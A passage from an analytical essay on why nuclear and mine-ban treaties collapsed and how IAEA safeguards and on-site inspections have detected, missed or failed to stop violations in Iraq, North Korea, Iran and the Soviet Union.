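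Putin called the American withdrawal a mistake but said that it did not threaten Russia. His government responded by dropping START II, a treaty that would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles but had never taken effect. A larger consequence came in 2018, when Putin presented a set of new nuclear weapons, including a nuclear-powered cruise missile, as Russia's answer to the withdrawal. He may have wanted these weapons anyway, but anyone who judged the withdrawal by its first few years would have missed them.

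### The INF Treaty

The INF Treaty banned all American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and the two sides destroyed 2,692 of them by 1991. In July 2014 the Obama administration accused Russia of testing a new cruise missile within the banned range. American officials later identified it as the 9M729. Russia eventually acknowledged the missile but said its maximum range was 480 kilometres.

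In November 2018 Dan Coats, then the US director of national intelligence, explained the US accusation against Russia. The treaty let a country test a missile meant for ships or aircraft at longer ranges from a fixed launcher on land. According to Coats, Russia fired the 9M729 from a fixed launcher to well beyond 500 kilometres, then from a mobile launcher to less than 500. Each test could pass as lawful, but together they gave Russia a mobile missile with a banned range. Inspections under the treaty had ended in 2001, so the United States relied on its own intelligence, most of which it kept secret. In January 2019 Russia displayed the missile's canister to foreign officers in Moscow, but they could not determine the missile's range from that.

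NATO members jointly declared in December 2018 that Russia was violating the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. Donald Trump had already announced that the United States would leave the treaty, and it ended on 2 August 2019.

Barack Obama had stayed in the INF Treaty despite the same accusation against Russia, partly because European allies valued the treaty. This suggests that the change of president was one cause of the withdrawal, but by 2018 Russia had also begun to deploy the disputed missile, and years of American protests had achieved nothing. China, which was not a member, had meanwhile built a large missile force. Admiral Harry Harris, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, told Congress in 2017 that the treaty would have banned about 95% of China's missiles if China had been a member. Donald Trump mentioned China when he announced the withdrawal, and the United States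 tested a formerly banned type of cruise missile sixteen days after the treaty ended.

Cheating mattered more to the end of the INF Treaty than to the end of the other two treaties with Russia. If Russia had complied, Trump would have had trouble winning allied support for leaving, though he might have left anyway because of China. Russia may have wanted to leave too. Its defence minister had raised the idea with the United States in the mid-2000s, because several of Russia's neighbours were acquiring intermediate-range missiles. A government that wants to leave a treaty has a reason to cheat secretly and wait, because the other side may then formally withdraw first and take the blame.

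### New START

New START's inspections stopped in March 2020 because of Covid-19. When the United States tried to resume them in August 2022, Russia refused, saying that Western sanctions and closed airspace kept its inspectors from travelling on equal terms. In February 2023 Putin suspended the treaty. He said the West was trying to defeat Russia in Ukraine and had helped Ukraine attack Russian bomber bases, so it could not expect to inspect those bases.

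Russia had no change of leader in these years, so turnover cannot explain why it suspended the treaty. The war in Ukraine can explain it, but Russia started that war, and the treaty had worked in earlier periods of bad relations, including the years after Russia seized Crimea.

In the United States, a change of government prolonged New START before a later one helped to end it. In 2020 the Trump administration wanted Russia to freeze all its nuclear warheads, including short-range ones, in return for an extension. The two governments had not agreed on terms when Joe Biden took office and extended the treaty for five years without conditions. If Trump had won the 2020 election, the treaty might have ended in February 2021.

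New START ended in February 2026 because its fixed term ran out, but that does not explain why nothing replaced it. A new binding agreement would have needed votes in the US Senate and the Russian parliament, but the two presidents could have kept to the old limits through parallel statements, as Putin had proposed. Trump instead called for a new, modernised treaty. At about the same time, the two governments agreed to reopen high-level military contacts, which had stopped in 2021.

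They have not agreed to any limits on warheads since then. The United States wants China in any new treaty, and the Pentagon estimated that China's arsenal grew from just over 200 warheads in 2020 to more than 600 in 2024. China refuses to join because the two larger powers still have several times as many warheads. In Shenzhen it agreed only to a dialogue on nuclear risks. At the NPT review conference in May 2026, negotiators removed even a request for talks on a successor to New START from the draft declaration, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026).

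### The Iran deal and its inspections

The JCPOA had a much weaker legal form than any of the treaties with Russia. Iran negotiated it with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, China and Russia, and none of them signed it. The State Department told Congress in November 2015 that it rested on political commitments and was neither a treaty nor an executive agreement. Obama could not have won Senate approval for a treaty, since 58 of the 100 senators supported a resolution to reject the deal in September 2015, two fewer than they needed to force a final vote. Earlier that year, 47 Republican senators had warned Iran's leaders in a letter that the next president could cancel the deal.

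In return for sanctions relief, Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67%, far below the roughly 90% that weapons designers prefer. It could keep up to 300 kilograms of this material in gas form and use up to 5,060 centrifuges to enrich uranium. It also had to stop enriching at Fordow, a plant inside a mountain. American officials estimated that under these limits Iran would need about a year to enrich enough uranium for one bomb, up from two or three months. Most of the limits were due to expire after 10 or 15 years.

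The IAEA could visit the main enrichment plant at Natanz every day, and instruments measured enrichment levels there continuously. Inspectors also tracked uranium from the mines onward and monitored the workshops that made centrifuge parts, so a secret enrichment plant would have needed secret supplies of both uranium and centrifuge parts. Iran also agreed to apply the Additional Protocol, which Brazil still refuses to do. If Iran kept inspectors out of a suspicious site, five of the deal's eight participants (the seven countries and the European Union) could order it to admit them, and the process could take no more than 24 days. Critics objected that this was long enough to hide small-scale work on bomb components, although traces of uranium are hard to remove.

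The deal also prevented Russia and China from using their vetoes in the UN Security Council to protect Iran from renewed sanctions. If any participant complained of a serious violation, UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and one of Iran's adversaries could veto that vote. This procedure, called snapback, was due to expire in October 2025.

### The American exit

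The IAEA's reports up to May 2018 found Iran within the main limits. Its stock of heavy water, which is used in certain reactors, went slightly over the ceiling twice in 2016, and Iran shipped the surplus abroad. The Trump administration certified Iran's compliance to Congress twice in 2017. Trump announced the American exit from the nuclear deal on 8 May 2018. The next day, Yukiya Amano, then the IAEA's director general, confirmed that Iran was carrying out its nuclear commitments.

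Trump objected mainly that the deal's limits would expire and that it did not cover Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups abroad. He also cited documents that Israeli agents had taken from a warehouse in Tehran, with new details of the weapons programme that Western governments and the IAEA believe Iran ran until 2003. The documents were good evidence that Iran had lied about that programme, but they did not show that it had broken the 2015 limits.

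The threat from Iran had not changed much in three years, and the inspectors had found no serious violation, so the change of government was the main cause of the US exit. The deal's weak legal form made the exit quick, but a stronger one might not have prevented it, since Bush and Trump both left treaties that the Senate had approved. The political support needed to win a Senate vote might have restrained Trump, because a deal that could win 67 votes would have had many Republican defenders when he took office.

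Iran stayed within the nuclear deal's limits for about a year after the United States left, hoping that European countries would make up for the trade it had lost. From July 2019 it exceeded the limits one at a time. Omer Ozgul, a former Turkish military attaché in Tehran, told TRT World that Israeli attacks prompted the largest increases in enrichment. Iran's parliament ordered enrichment to 20% after the nuclear scientist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh was assassinated in late 2020, and Iran began enriching to 60% after sabotage at Natanz the next year. The timing supports his claim, but each increase also gave Iran more bargaining power. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol and the deal's extra monitoring.

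Biden saved New START but failed to revive the JCPOA. Iranian negotiators wanted a guarantee that no later president would leave the deal again, which Biden had no power to give. In June 2021 Iran also elected a hardline president, Ebrahim Raisi, after the authorities barred his main rivals from running. Countries often rejoin organisations they leave, but the US exit had made Iran less willing to accept the old terms, and Iran had meanwhile gained technical knowledge that a new deal could not remove.

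### The strikes and the loss of inspections

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's 35-country Board of Governors found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Iran had failed to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined in. Over twelve days they destroyed or badly damaged three enrichment plants. Iran then suspended its cooperation with the agency.

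Before the attack, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60%. That stock contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235. The agency considers 25 kilograms roughly enough for a bomb, so Iran could make about ten if it enriched the uranium further. In November 2025 the agency reported that it had lost "continuity of knowledge" about Iran's nuclear material (Los Angeles Times, *U.N. watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*, 2025). The term refers to the unbroken record of seals, cameras and visits that lets inspectors rely on an earlier count.

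Some inspections resumed, and by February 2026 inspectors had visited every undamaged facility at least once, except a power station under construction, according to AP's *UN nuclear watchdog says it’s unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026). On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked again and killed Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader since 1989. Since then inspectors have visited only the Bushehr power reactor, in June and September. Under the agency's guidelines they should check highly enriched uranium every month, but by late November 2026 they had not seen Iran's for 17 months.

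One gap in monitoring predates the bombing. Iran told the UN nuclear agency in June 2025 about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors were due to visit on the day Israel attacked. WOKV's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports that the agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it holds nuclear material. The same AP story reports that Iran refuses to discuss inspections under threat of attack and complains of an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme.

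Iran's complaint is an extreme case of the transparency-security trade-off. Inspectors who found the surviving uranium would have to report on it, and Iran's enemies might then know what to bomb. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the strikes increased the amount of inspection other countries need and reduced the amount Iran can safely accept, so there may now be no level that satisfies both sides. The argument is also convenient for Iran, which had avoided questions about undeclared uranium for years before the strikes.

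In November 2026 the IAEA said it could no longer conclude that Iran had kept its declared nuclear material in peaceful use, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. The last count, taken 17 months earlier, still sets an approximate upper limit on how much enriched material Iran has, because its known enrichment plants were in ruins and it could not easily have enriched much more. The count would set no such limit if the material could copy itself.

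On 9 September 2026 the IAEA Board voted by 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. After the previous referral, in 2006, the Council ordered Iran to stop some nuclear work and later imposed sanctions. The Council is unlikely to act this time because Russia and China, which voted against the referral, can veto any measure, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). A veto could not block snapback, but Britain, France and Germany used that mechanism in August 2025, shortly before it expired. UN sanctions returned the next month, although Russia and China do not recognise them.

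In June 2026, the United States and Iran signed a preliminary agreement to end the war, and Iran pledged not to build a nuclear weapon. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, said such a pledge would need "very strong" verification (Al-Monitor, *UN says Iran nuclear pledge needs 'very strong' verification*, 2026). Talks on the details had stalled by the autumn. On 29 November, Iran's nuclear chief said the IAEA could not demand inspections while it refused to condemn the strikes (The Times of Israel, *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes*, 2026).

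### A religious ruling after the death of its author

For two decades Iranian officials had cited another restraint, Ali Khamenei's fatwa, or religious ruling, against nuclear weapons. Shapoo (2026), in *With Ali Khamenei gone, who will restrain Iran from pursuing nuclear weapons?*, traces it to an oral statement in October 2003. Critics say no formal text existed, and that diplomats later used the word "fatwa" for a paragraph in a message Khamenei sent to a 2010 conference. Khamenei sometimes forbade building the weapons, and at other times seemed to forbid only their use. Shapoo thinks the ruling still mattered, because a public prohibition from the highest religious authority made a reversal politically difficult.

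Sources disagree on whether Ali Khamenei's nuclear fatwa outlived him. Naqvi, in *The atomic fatwa*, argues that in Shia law a scholar's ruling loses most of its force when he dies, whereas a government decree stays in force until a successor repeals it. On this view, Iran limited how long its ban would last by presenting it as a matter of faith. The National's *Did Ali Khamenei’s ‘nuclear fatwa’ die with him?* (2026) argues that the ruling can survive, but only if his successors repeat it.

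The Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses the supreme leader, elected Khamenei's son Mojtaba on 8 March 2026. In November Iranian officials were still treating the policy against nuclear weapons as unchanged, but more and more clerics and officials wanted to abandon it, according to a New York Times report cited by The Insider. If those clerics and officials are still asking the government to drop the pledge, the ban did not end automatically with Khamenei's rule.

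Mojtaba Khamenei inherited the old ruling coalition, so he fits the turnover trap's description of a dangerous autocratic successor. But he took power a week after a foreign attack killed his father. A more cautious successor, or the father himself, might also have reconsidered the bomb after two wars in nine months, so we cannot use Iran's case to separate the effect of turnover from the effect of the threat.

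### Whether Iran will leave the NPT

In late March 2026, Iranian lawmakers submitted a bill to leave the NPT, repeal the law implementing the JCPOA and seek a new nuclear agreement with friendly countries (Iran International, *Bill to quit NPT, overhaul nuclear policy submitted in Iran*, 2026). The lawmakers argued that membership had not protected Iran from attack. Tehran Times' *Iranian lawmakers push bill to exit NPT* quotes a parliamentary spokesman who called continued membership "meaningless" but said that Iran still did not want nuclear weapons.

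The idea gained more senior support on 12 November, when the Assembly of Experts asked the government to study withdrawal and revise the country's defence doctrine, according to La Nouvelle Tribune (2026). By then, however, the American midterm elections seemed to have made another full-scale attack less likely, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026).

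Other Iranians oppose withdrawing from the treaty. Ali Jannati, a former minister, said that even talking about withdrawal would bring another war, according to *Iran considers leaving the nuclear non-proliferation treaty* (Khatiri, 2026), written for the hawkish Middle East Forum. Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi said on 1 November that Iran remained a member and kept its commitments. Iran was still in the treaty at the end of the month.

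If Iran withdrew from the NPT, it could cite two bombing campaigns as the "extraordinary events" that the withdrawal clause requires. Its safeguards agreement would also lapse, leaving it outside both, like North Korea. Fear of sanctions or an attack may keep other reluctant members in the treaty, but it gives Iran less reason to stay, because Iran has already suffered both as a member. Iran would still lose a diplomatic benefit by leaving, because membership lets Russia and China defend it as a country with a right to peaceful nuclear technology.

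### The 2026 review conference

The NPT's 191 members met in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026 for the review they hold about every five years. The United States and Iran argued throughout, and the conference ended without an agreed declaration for the third time in a row, according to AP's *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026). The conference president, Vietnam's Do Hung Viet, produced four drafts. By the last, negotiators had removed both the statement that Iran was failing to comply and any expression of concern about North Korea.

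The remaining sentence said that Iran could never seek or develop nuclear weapons, and even that was disputed. Viet called it "a very important reason" for the failure, according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). He never put the text to a decision, so no country had to block it openly. He then proposed a procedural agreement to strengthen future reviews, but Russia, China and Iran blocked it, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026). The members did adopt technical arrangements for the next round of meetings.

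A failed review does not end the NPT. Its original term was 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. If they had chosen another fixed term, it might have come up for renewal at a conference like this one and could have lapsed, as New START did. But an indefinite treaty can also lose support without anyone having to decide whether to keep it. Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, finds the members still divided in November over disarmament, the spread of weapons and the peaceful use of nuclear energy.

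### Comparing the four causes

| Agreement | Turnover | Changed threat | Alleged cheating | Legal form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty | Probably decisive for the timing | North Korean and other new missiles | None cited in 2001 | Strong, but six months' notice was enough |
| INF Treaty | Important | China's missiles | Important; Russia denied it | Strong, but six months' notice was enough |
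| New START | Delayed the end in 2021 | War in Ukraine, China's growing arsenal | Russia refused inspections | Fixed term set the date |
| JCPOA (US exit) | Main cause | Little change since 2015 | IAEA found Iran within the main limits | Weak; made the exit quick |

Accusations of cheating were a poor predictor of when these agreements ended. The United States stayed in the ABM Treaty after the Soviet Union had admitted a violation, and it left the JCPOA while inspectors were reporting that Iran was complying. An agreement's legal form was also a poor predictor, except in the case of New START, which had an expiry date.

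It is hard to separate the effect of a change of government from the effect of a new threat, because new leaders can see different dangers in the same facts. Clinton and Bush both knew about North Korea's rocket, but only Bush thought it justified leaving the ABM Treaty. A better test would be a case where several different kinds of government faced the same threat at once.

### The mine ban as a test

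The Ottawa Convention of 1997 bans antipersonnel mines, which explode when a person steps on or near them. No country left it until 2025, when Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice in June, Finland in July and Poland in August. The last of these withdrawals took effect in February 2026. All five border Russia, which never joined the convention and has laid mines across much of Ukraine. Nobody had accused the five of cheating, and Finland and Poland had each destroyed about a million mines after joining.

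The withdrawals did not follow any particular kind of political change, which suggests that ideology did not cause them. Finland moved to the right in 2023, and in the same year Poland replaced a nationalist government with a centrist one. Lithuania moved to the left in 2024. Estonia's prime minister came from the same party as his predecessor. Opposition parties also widely supported the withdrawals, which passed by 107 votes to 0 in Lithuania, 413 to 15 in Poland and 157 to 18 in Finland.

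This is good evidence that the threat mattered more than who was in power, but it does not explain why the five waited until 2025. Russia had seized Crimea in 2014 and launched its full invasion in 2022. Some of the delay was probably because armies needed time to study the war and decide whether mines were worth having. In November 2024 the United States also agreed to supply Ukraine with antipersonnel mines, which may have made them seem more acceptable. Then Trump's return in January 2025 made European governments less sure of American protection. If that influenced the five, the change of government in Washington contributed to their withdrawals.

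Norway also borders Russia, but it stayed in the convention and criticised Finland for leaving, so the threat from Russia alone may not be enough to explain the withdrawals. Norway's border with Russia is only about 200 kilometres long, compared with more than 1,300 for Finland's, so it may have less use for mines. But Norway had also hosted the talks that produced the convention, while Finland joined only in 2012, after years of reluctance. The threat seems to have been necessary for the withdrawals, and governments less committed to the ban gave way to it first.

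The convention's withdrawal clause may have hurried the countries that left. Withdrawal normally takes effect six months after notice, but a country at war when the six months end remains bound until the war is over. The drafters wanted to keep the ban in force when armies would most want to break it, but the rule also gives a government that expects an invasion a reason to leave while the country is still at peace. Ukraine, already at war, could not lawfully leave. In July 2025 it declared that it was suspending its obligations, although the convention has no provision for that.

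## What inspections have found, missed and changed

Members of the mine ban report on their own compliance, and the ban has no inspectors. Nuclear safeguards involve far more checking. In 2023, IAEA staff spent 14,302 days in the field, checked 26,000 seals and maintained 1,376 cameras at nuclear plants. The agency's inspectors missed a secret bomb programme in Iraq. Twelve years later, the agency reported correctly on the same country, but its report did not prevent a war.

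### How safeguards work

Inspectors have to decide how much missing material matters and how soon they need to notice. The IAEA bases the amount on rough estimates of what a bomb requires, allowing for losses in manufacturing. These estimates, which it calls significant quantities, are 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of the uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

The deadline depends on how long a state would need to turn the material into bomb parts if everything else were ready. The agency estimates 7 to 10 days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal, and 1 to 3 months if it is still inside used reactor fuel. Low-enriched uranium would take 3 to 12 months because it needs further enrichment. Inspectors have traditionally aimed to check separated plutonium and fresh highly enriched uranium every month, used fuel every three months and low-enriched uranium once a year. A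 state that already had the metal could therefore finish the parts between two monthly visits.

Inspectors can't measure everything, so they take samples. Suppose a store holds 200 containers with a kilogram of plutonium in each, and the government empties eight of them. Inspectors who check 17 containers at random have about an even chance of finding an empty one. For a 95% chance, they have to check 62. The International Atomic Energy Agency aims for 90–95% with the most sensitive material, according to Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023). The government could instead take 40 grams from every container, which a rough check would miss but a precise measurement would show. Inspectors therefore make quick checks of many containers and careful measurements of a few.

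An advisory group proposed the significant quantities in 1977 as provisional guidelines, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. Critics think they are too high by a factor of two to eight. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, notes that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms for plutonium, and estimates that the IAEA would have to inspect about twice as often if it used that figure. In the example, inspectors would have to check 105 containers instead of 62. Moore considers the agency chronically underfunded, so its members have a financial reason to keep the current quantities.

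Inspectors use seals and cameras to keep their count of nuclear material valid between visits. When they return to a sealed store, they first check whether anyone has opened or replaced the seal. Governments might try to defeat these checks with dummy fuel rods, or by borrowing material from another plant while the inspectors are there. Inspectors also use environmental sampling, in which they wipe surfaces with cotton cloths and send the dust to laboratories. The laboratories can tell from single particles how highly the uranium was enriched, which can reveal work done years earlier.

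All these checks are good at showing whether a declaration is correct, meaning that the declared material is where the government says it is. Showing that a declaration is complete is much harder, because inspectors have to look for material and buildings the government has not mentioned.

### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq ratified the NPT in 1969, and inspectors regularly visited its research reactors at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. Iraqi scientists were secretly working on uranium enrichment in other buildings on the same site, which the inspectors had no routine right to enter. Elsewhere, Iraq was building plants for calutrons, machines that separate uranium isotopes with large magnets. The United States had used calutrons to enrich uranium for the Hiroshima bomb but later abandoned them as inefficient, so foreign intelligence agencies did not expect Iraq to build them.

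After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council ordered it to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes and gave inspectors much wider powers. In June an IAEA team photographed trucks carrying calutron parts away from a military site while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. In September another team found papers on bomb design and refused to give them back, so Iraqi troops held the team in a car park for four days.

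After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq also began a crash programme to make one bomb from the uranium in reactor fuel that inspectors were monitoring, but the war stopped the work. Inspectors learned of this plan only in 1995, after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected. Coe and Vaynman attribute his defection to a family dispute, so inspectors owed some of their most important discoveries to luck.

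Baker finds no case of a country trying to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a plant under comprehensive safeguards, which cover all such material in a country. Iraq's crash programme is at least close to an exception. But his general point is sound, since most governments that wanted a bomb avoided inspected plants. Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret nuclear facilities while under comprehensive safeguards, without the IAEA noticing.

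The diplomats who designed the system in the early 1970s had left this gap partly on purpose. They expected intelligence agencies to find secret plants and thought most countries could not build all the plants needed to make a bomb. They also believed no government would let inspectors go wherever they liked. Baker reports these explanations but warns that the experts who offer them cite little evidence.

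### The Additional Protocol

Rafael Grossi, who later became head of the IAEA, compared Iraq's effect on safeguards to Chernobyl's effect on reactor safety. In 1993 the agency began a reform called Programme 93+2. The agency found that it already had some unused powers, such as taking environmental samples and asking for the designs of new plants earlier. Other powers needed each country's consent, and the agency wrote these into the model Additional Protocol of 1997.

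A country that adopts the protocol must also declare its uranium mines, its factories for centrifuge parts, its nuclear research that uses no nuclear material, and the other buildings on its nuclear sites. Inspectors can visit these places at 24 hours' notice, or two hours in some cases. They can also ask to take samples anywhere else in the country, although the government may say it cannot allow this and offer another way to answer the inspectors' question.

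If inspectors find no sign of diversion or secret work, the IAEA can draw the "broader conclusion" that all of a country's nuclear material is in peaceful use. In 2024 it drew that conclusion for 75 of the 137 countries that had both comprehensive safeguards and the protocol. For 61 others, it could confirm peaceful use only for the material they had declared. Another 45 countries had comprehensive safeguards without the protocol.

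A cooperative government can also lose the broader conclusion. According to an EU statement to the agency's board, Ukraine did not receive it for 2025 because the war kept inspectors from some of its declared material, although the inspectors found nothing suspicious.

Nobody has found a secret enrichment or plutonium plant that a country built or ran while it was applying the protocol. Baker counts this as a success but says the protocol is nearly untested. A government that plans to cheat may refuse to adopt it, and any cheating that has stayed hidden would be missing from the record. The agency also relies heavily on tips from national intelligence services to decide where to look, so it repeats some of their mistakes. A change of government in a country that supplies tips could reduce how many the agency receives.

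### The clean report of 2003

UN inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, just before the United States and Britain bombed it, and returned in November 2002. On 7 March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, told the Security Council that his inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. He also said that documents describing an Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger were not authentic. Hans Blix, who led the chemical, biological and missile inspectors, had more unanswered questions and wanted several more months. The United States and its allies invaded on 20 March.

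American investigators later concluded that Iraq had no such weapons and had suspended its programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. According to Coe and Vaynman, American intelligence had relied almost entirely on presumption. Because Iraq had hidden so much before 1991, analysts were neither surprised nor reassured when they found no direct evidence.

A short calculation shows why a clean inspection may not persuade a suspicious government. Let q be the probability it gives to a secret programme before the inspection, and d the chance that inspectors would find such a programme if it existed. After they find nothing, the probability should fall to

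q(1 − d) / [q(1 − d) + (1 − q)]

An official who is 90% sure that a country has a secret programme, and who thinks inspectors would find half of all such programmes, should still be 82% sure after they find nothing. One who starts at 30% should fall to 18%. If inspectors would find nine programmes in ten, the first official should fall to 47%, which might still seem too high to ignore. Inspectors can therefore reassure an undecided government much more easily than one that has made up its mind. A government that wants a war for other reasons may not base its decision on what inspectors find.

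Iraq contributed to the error by obstructing inspectors for years. Coe and Vaynman argue that it did so because it thought the United States would use what the inspectors learned to overthrow Saddam, not because it still had weapons to hide. American intelligence did use the inspections of the 1990s to spy on Iraq, and many of the targets bombed in 1998 belonged to the services that protected Saddam. Iraq had good reason to limit inspections, but each limit made it harder to believe Iraq when it denied having weapons.

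### North Korea's missing plutonium

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not accept inspections until 1992. It then declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium from damaged fuel rods, all in one operation in 1990. Inspectors checked this claim against samples from the equipment at its Yongbyon nuclear site.

Plutonium from a reactor contains some plutonium-241, half of which decays into americium-241 in about 14 years. Chemical separation removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since then shows when the separation took place. After t years, the ratio of americium-241 to plutonium-241 is approximately

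e^(0.0485t) − 1

This is about 5% after one year, 10% after two and 16% after three. If North Korea's declaration had been true, the samples would all have been about two years old. Instead, the inspectors found evidence of separation in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The waste also did not match the plutonium it had supposedly come from. The inspectors could tell that the declaration was false, but not whether the missing plutonium was a matter of grams or kilograms.

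American satellite pictures showed two sites in North Korea that seemed to hold more nuclear waste. In February 1993 the IAEA asked to inspect them. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the NPT. It suspended its withdrawal in June, a day before it would have taken effect. In 1994 it unloaded its reactor without letting inspectors select fuel rods for later measurement, which destroyed much of the evidence about how much plutonium it had made.

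Fred Iklé, a strategist who later ran the American arms control agency, anticipated this problem in *After Detection—What?* (1961). He argued that negotiators focused too much on how to detect violations, because a government thinking about cheating also considers what will happen if it is caught and how it might escape the penalty. Iklé expected democracies to respond slowly, because the evidence would be open to dispute and rearming would be expensive and unpopular.

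The evidence on North Korea was good, but governments had no good way to respond to it. China opposed sanctions. The Clinton administration considered bombing Yongbyon but feared a war that could kill hundreds of thousands of people in South Korea. After former president Jimmy Carter visited Pyongyang, the administration made a deal with North Korea instead.

Under the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea shut its reactor and plutonium plant and stopped building two larger reactors. The United States promised 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year and agreed to arrange the construction of two power reactors less suited to making bombs. IAEA inspectors monitored the freeze. But North Korea did not have to account for its earlier plutonium until work on the power reactors was well advanced, so it kept whatever it had hidden.

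### How the Agreed Framework collapsed

Kim Il Sung died in July 1994, before anyone had signed the agreement, but his son Kim Jong Il completed the deal. In November the Republicans, many of whom thought it rewarded cheating, won control of Congress. After that, fuel deliveries were often late, and construction of the reactors fell years behind.

George W. Bush, who took office in 2001, was more hostile to the agreement than Clinton had been. In October 2002 his officials accused North Korea of a secret programme to enrich uranium. The United States and its partners stopped supplying fuel oil, and in December North Korea removed the seals and cameras and expelled the inspectors. It announced its final withdrawal from the NPT on 10 January 2003 and tested a bomb on 9 October 2006. The Security Council imposed no sanctions over the nuclear programme until after the test.

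Bush's defenders say that North Korea broke the deal first by seeking enrichment technology from Pakistan in the 1990s. His critics say that Clinton's officials also had signs of this and planned to deal with it while keeping the plutonium freeze. Both sides are probably right about the facts. North Korea did have an enrichment programme, and in 2010 it showed visiting American scientists a modern plant. But in 2002 it was probably years from producing enough enriched uranium for a bomb, whereas it could begin separating plutonium within weeks of the inspectors leaving. The change of government in America probably determined when the freeze ended, though a Democratic president would have faced the same evidence of cheating.

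For eight years the inspectors confirmed, as the agreement required, that North Korea was not making plutonium at Yongbyon. The new administration was worried that North Korea might have an enrichment plant somewhere else, which the inspectors could not check.

### Living beside the missile factory

From July 1988, up to 30 American inspectors at a time lived beside the Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk under the INF Treaty. Soviet inspectors lived near an American plant in Utah. Votkinsk had assembled the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and it still made the SS-25, a permitted missile with a very similar first stage. The Americans could measure any vehicle large enough to hold an SS-20 as it left, and they later installed an X-ray machine for railway wagons.

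The START I treaty applied the same method to long-range missiles. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) describes its principle as following each weapon from the time it enters the accounts until it is destroyed or converted. The last American inspectors left Votkinsk in December 2009, when START I expired.

New START had no resident inspectors. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) suggests that this was because the United States and Russia wanted to save money and trusted each other more by then. Baker reports a view that the earlier monitoring had not been very useful. Some American senators disagreed, because the monitoring had given the United States an independent count of new Russian missiles.

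By early 2023 the two countries had carried out 328 inspections under New START. On a typical visit to a missile base, the hosts said how many warheads each missile carried, and the inspectors chose one missile to check. The hosts opened its nose, keeping the warheads covered, and the inspectors counted the shapes under the covers. A false declaration would have been risky because the hosts did not know which missile the inspectors would choose. But the inspectors visited only declared places, so finding a hidden missile depended on satellites and spies.

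Each treaty also had a commission where the two sides could settle disputes in private. Mayhew and colleagues, who include a former Soviet and Russian negotiator, think that the INF Treaty collapsed partly because the two governments did not make full use of its commission. They advise raising suspicions early and confidentially, before anyone has taken a public position. This would probably help with honest misunderstandings. But the United States raised its concerns about the disputed Russian missile privately in 2013, a year before it made the accusation public, and meetings of the commission in 2016 and 2017 did not help. Private talks also give a deliberate violator more time.

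### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

In 1983, American satellites found a Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk that was too big to hide. The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outwards, because a radar in the interior could help guide interceptors. This one was hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border and faced northeast across Siberia. The Soviet Union said it was for tracking objects in space.

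In September 1987 the Soviet government let American congressmen walk through the unfinished radar station. They doubted that it could guide interceptors, but its location still violated the treaty. The Reagan administration said it would not conclude a new treaty on strategic weapons until the radar was dismantled. When Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze admitted the violation to the Soviet parliament in October 1989, he claimed that the leadership had needed four years to learn the truth. Memoirs by Soviet officials suggest that military planners knew from the start and chose the site because building in the far north would have cost more.

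The United States needed only satellites to detect this violation, but it waited six years for an admission. The change of leadership in Moscow helped, because Mikhail Gorbachev had not ordered the radar and it was blocking agreements he wanted. But he had been in power for more than four years when Shevardnadze admitted the violation, so the change of leadership was not enough by itself. American pressure gave Gorbachev a reason to act, and the United States could apply that pressure because it had stayed in the treaty and was negotiating another.

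New leaders have exposed their predecessors' secrets elsewhere too. Baker lists Yugoslavia, Brazil, South Africa, Iraq and Libya as places where a change of leader or of incentives revealed a hidden nuclear programme. After Romania's communist government fell, the new government invited the IAEA in 1992 to investigate a small plutonium experiment that the old one had concealed. The expectation that a successor will reveal violations may deter some cheating, though it is less likely to deter a government that expects to stay in power indefinitely.

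### The chemical weapons record

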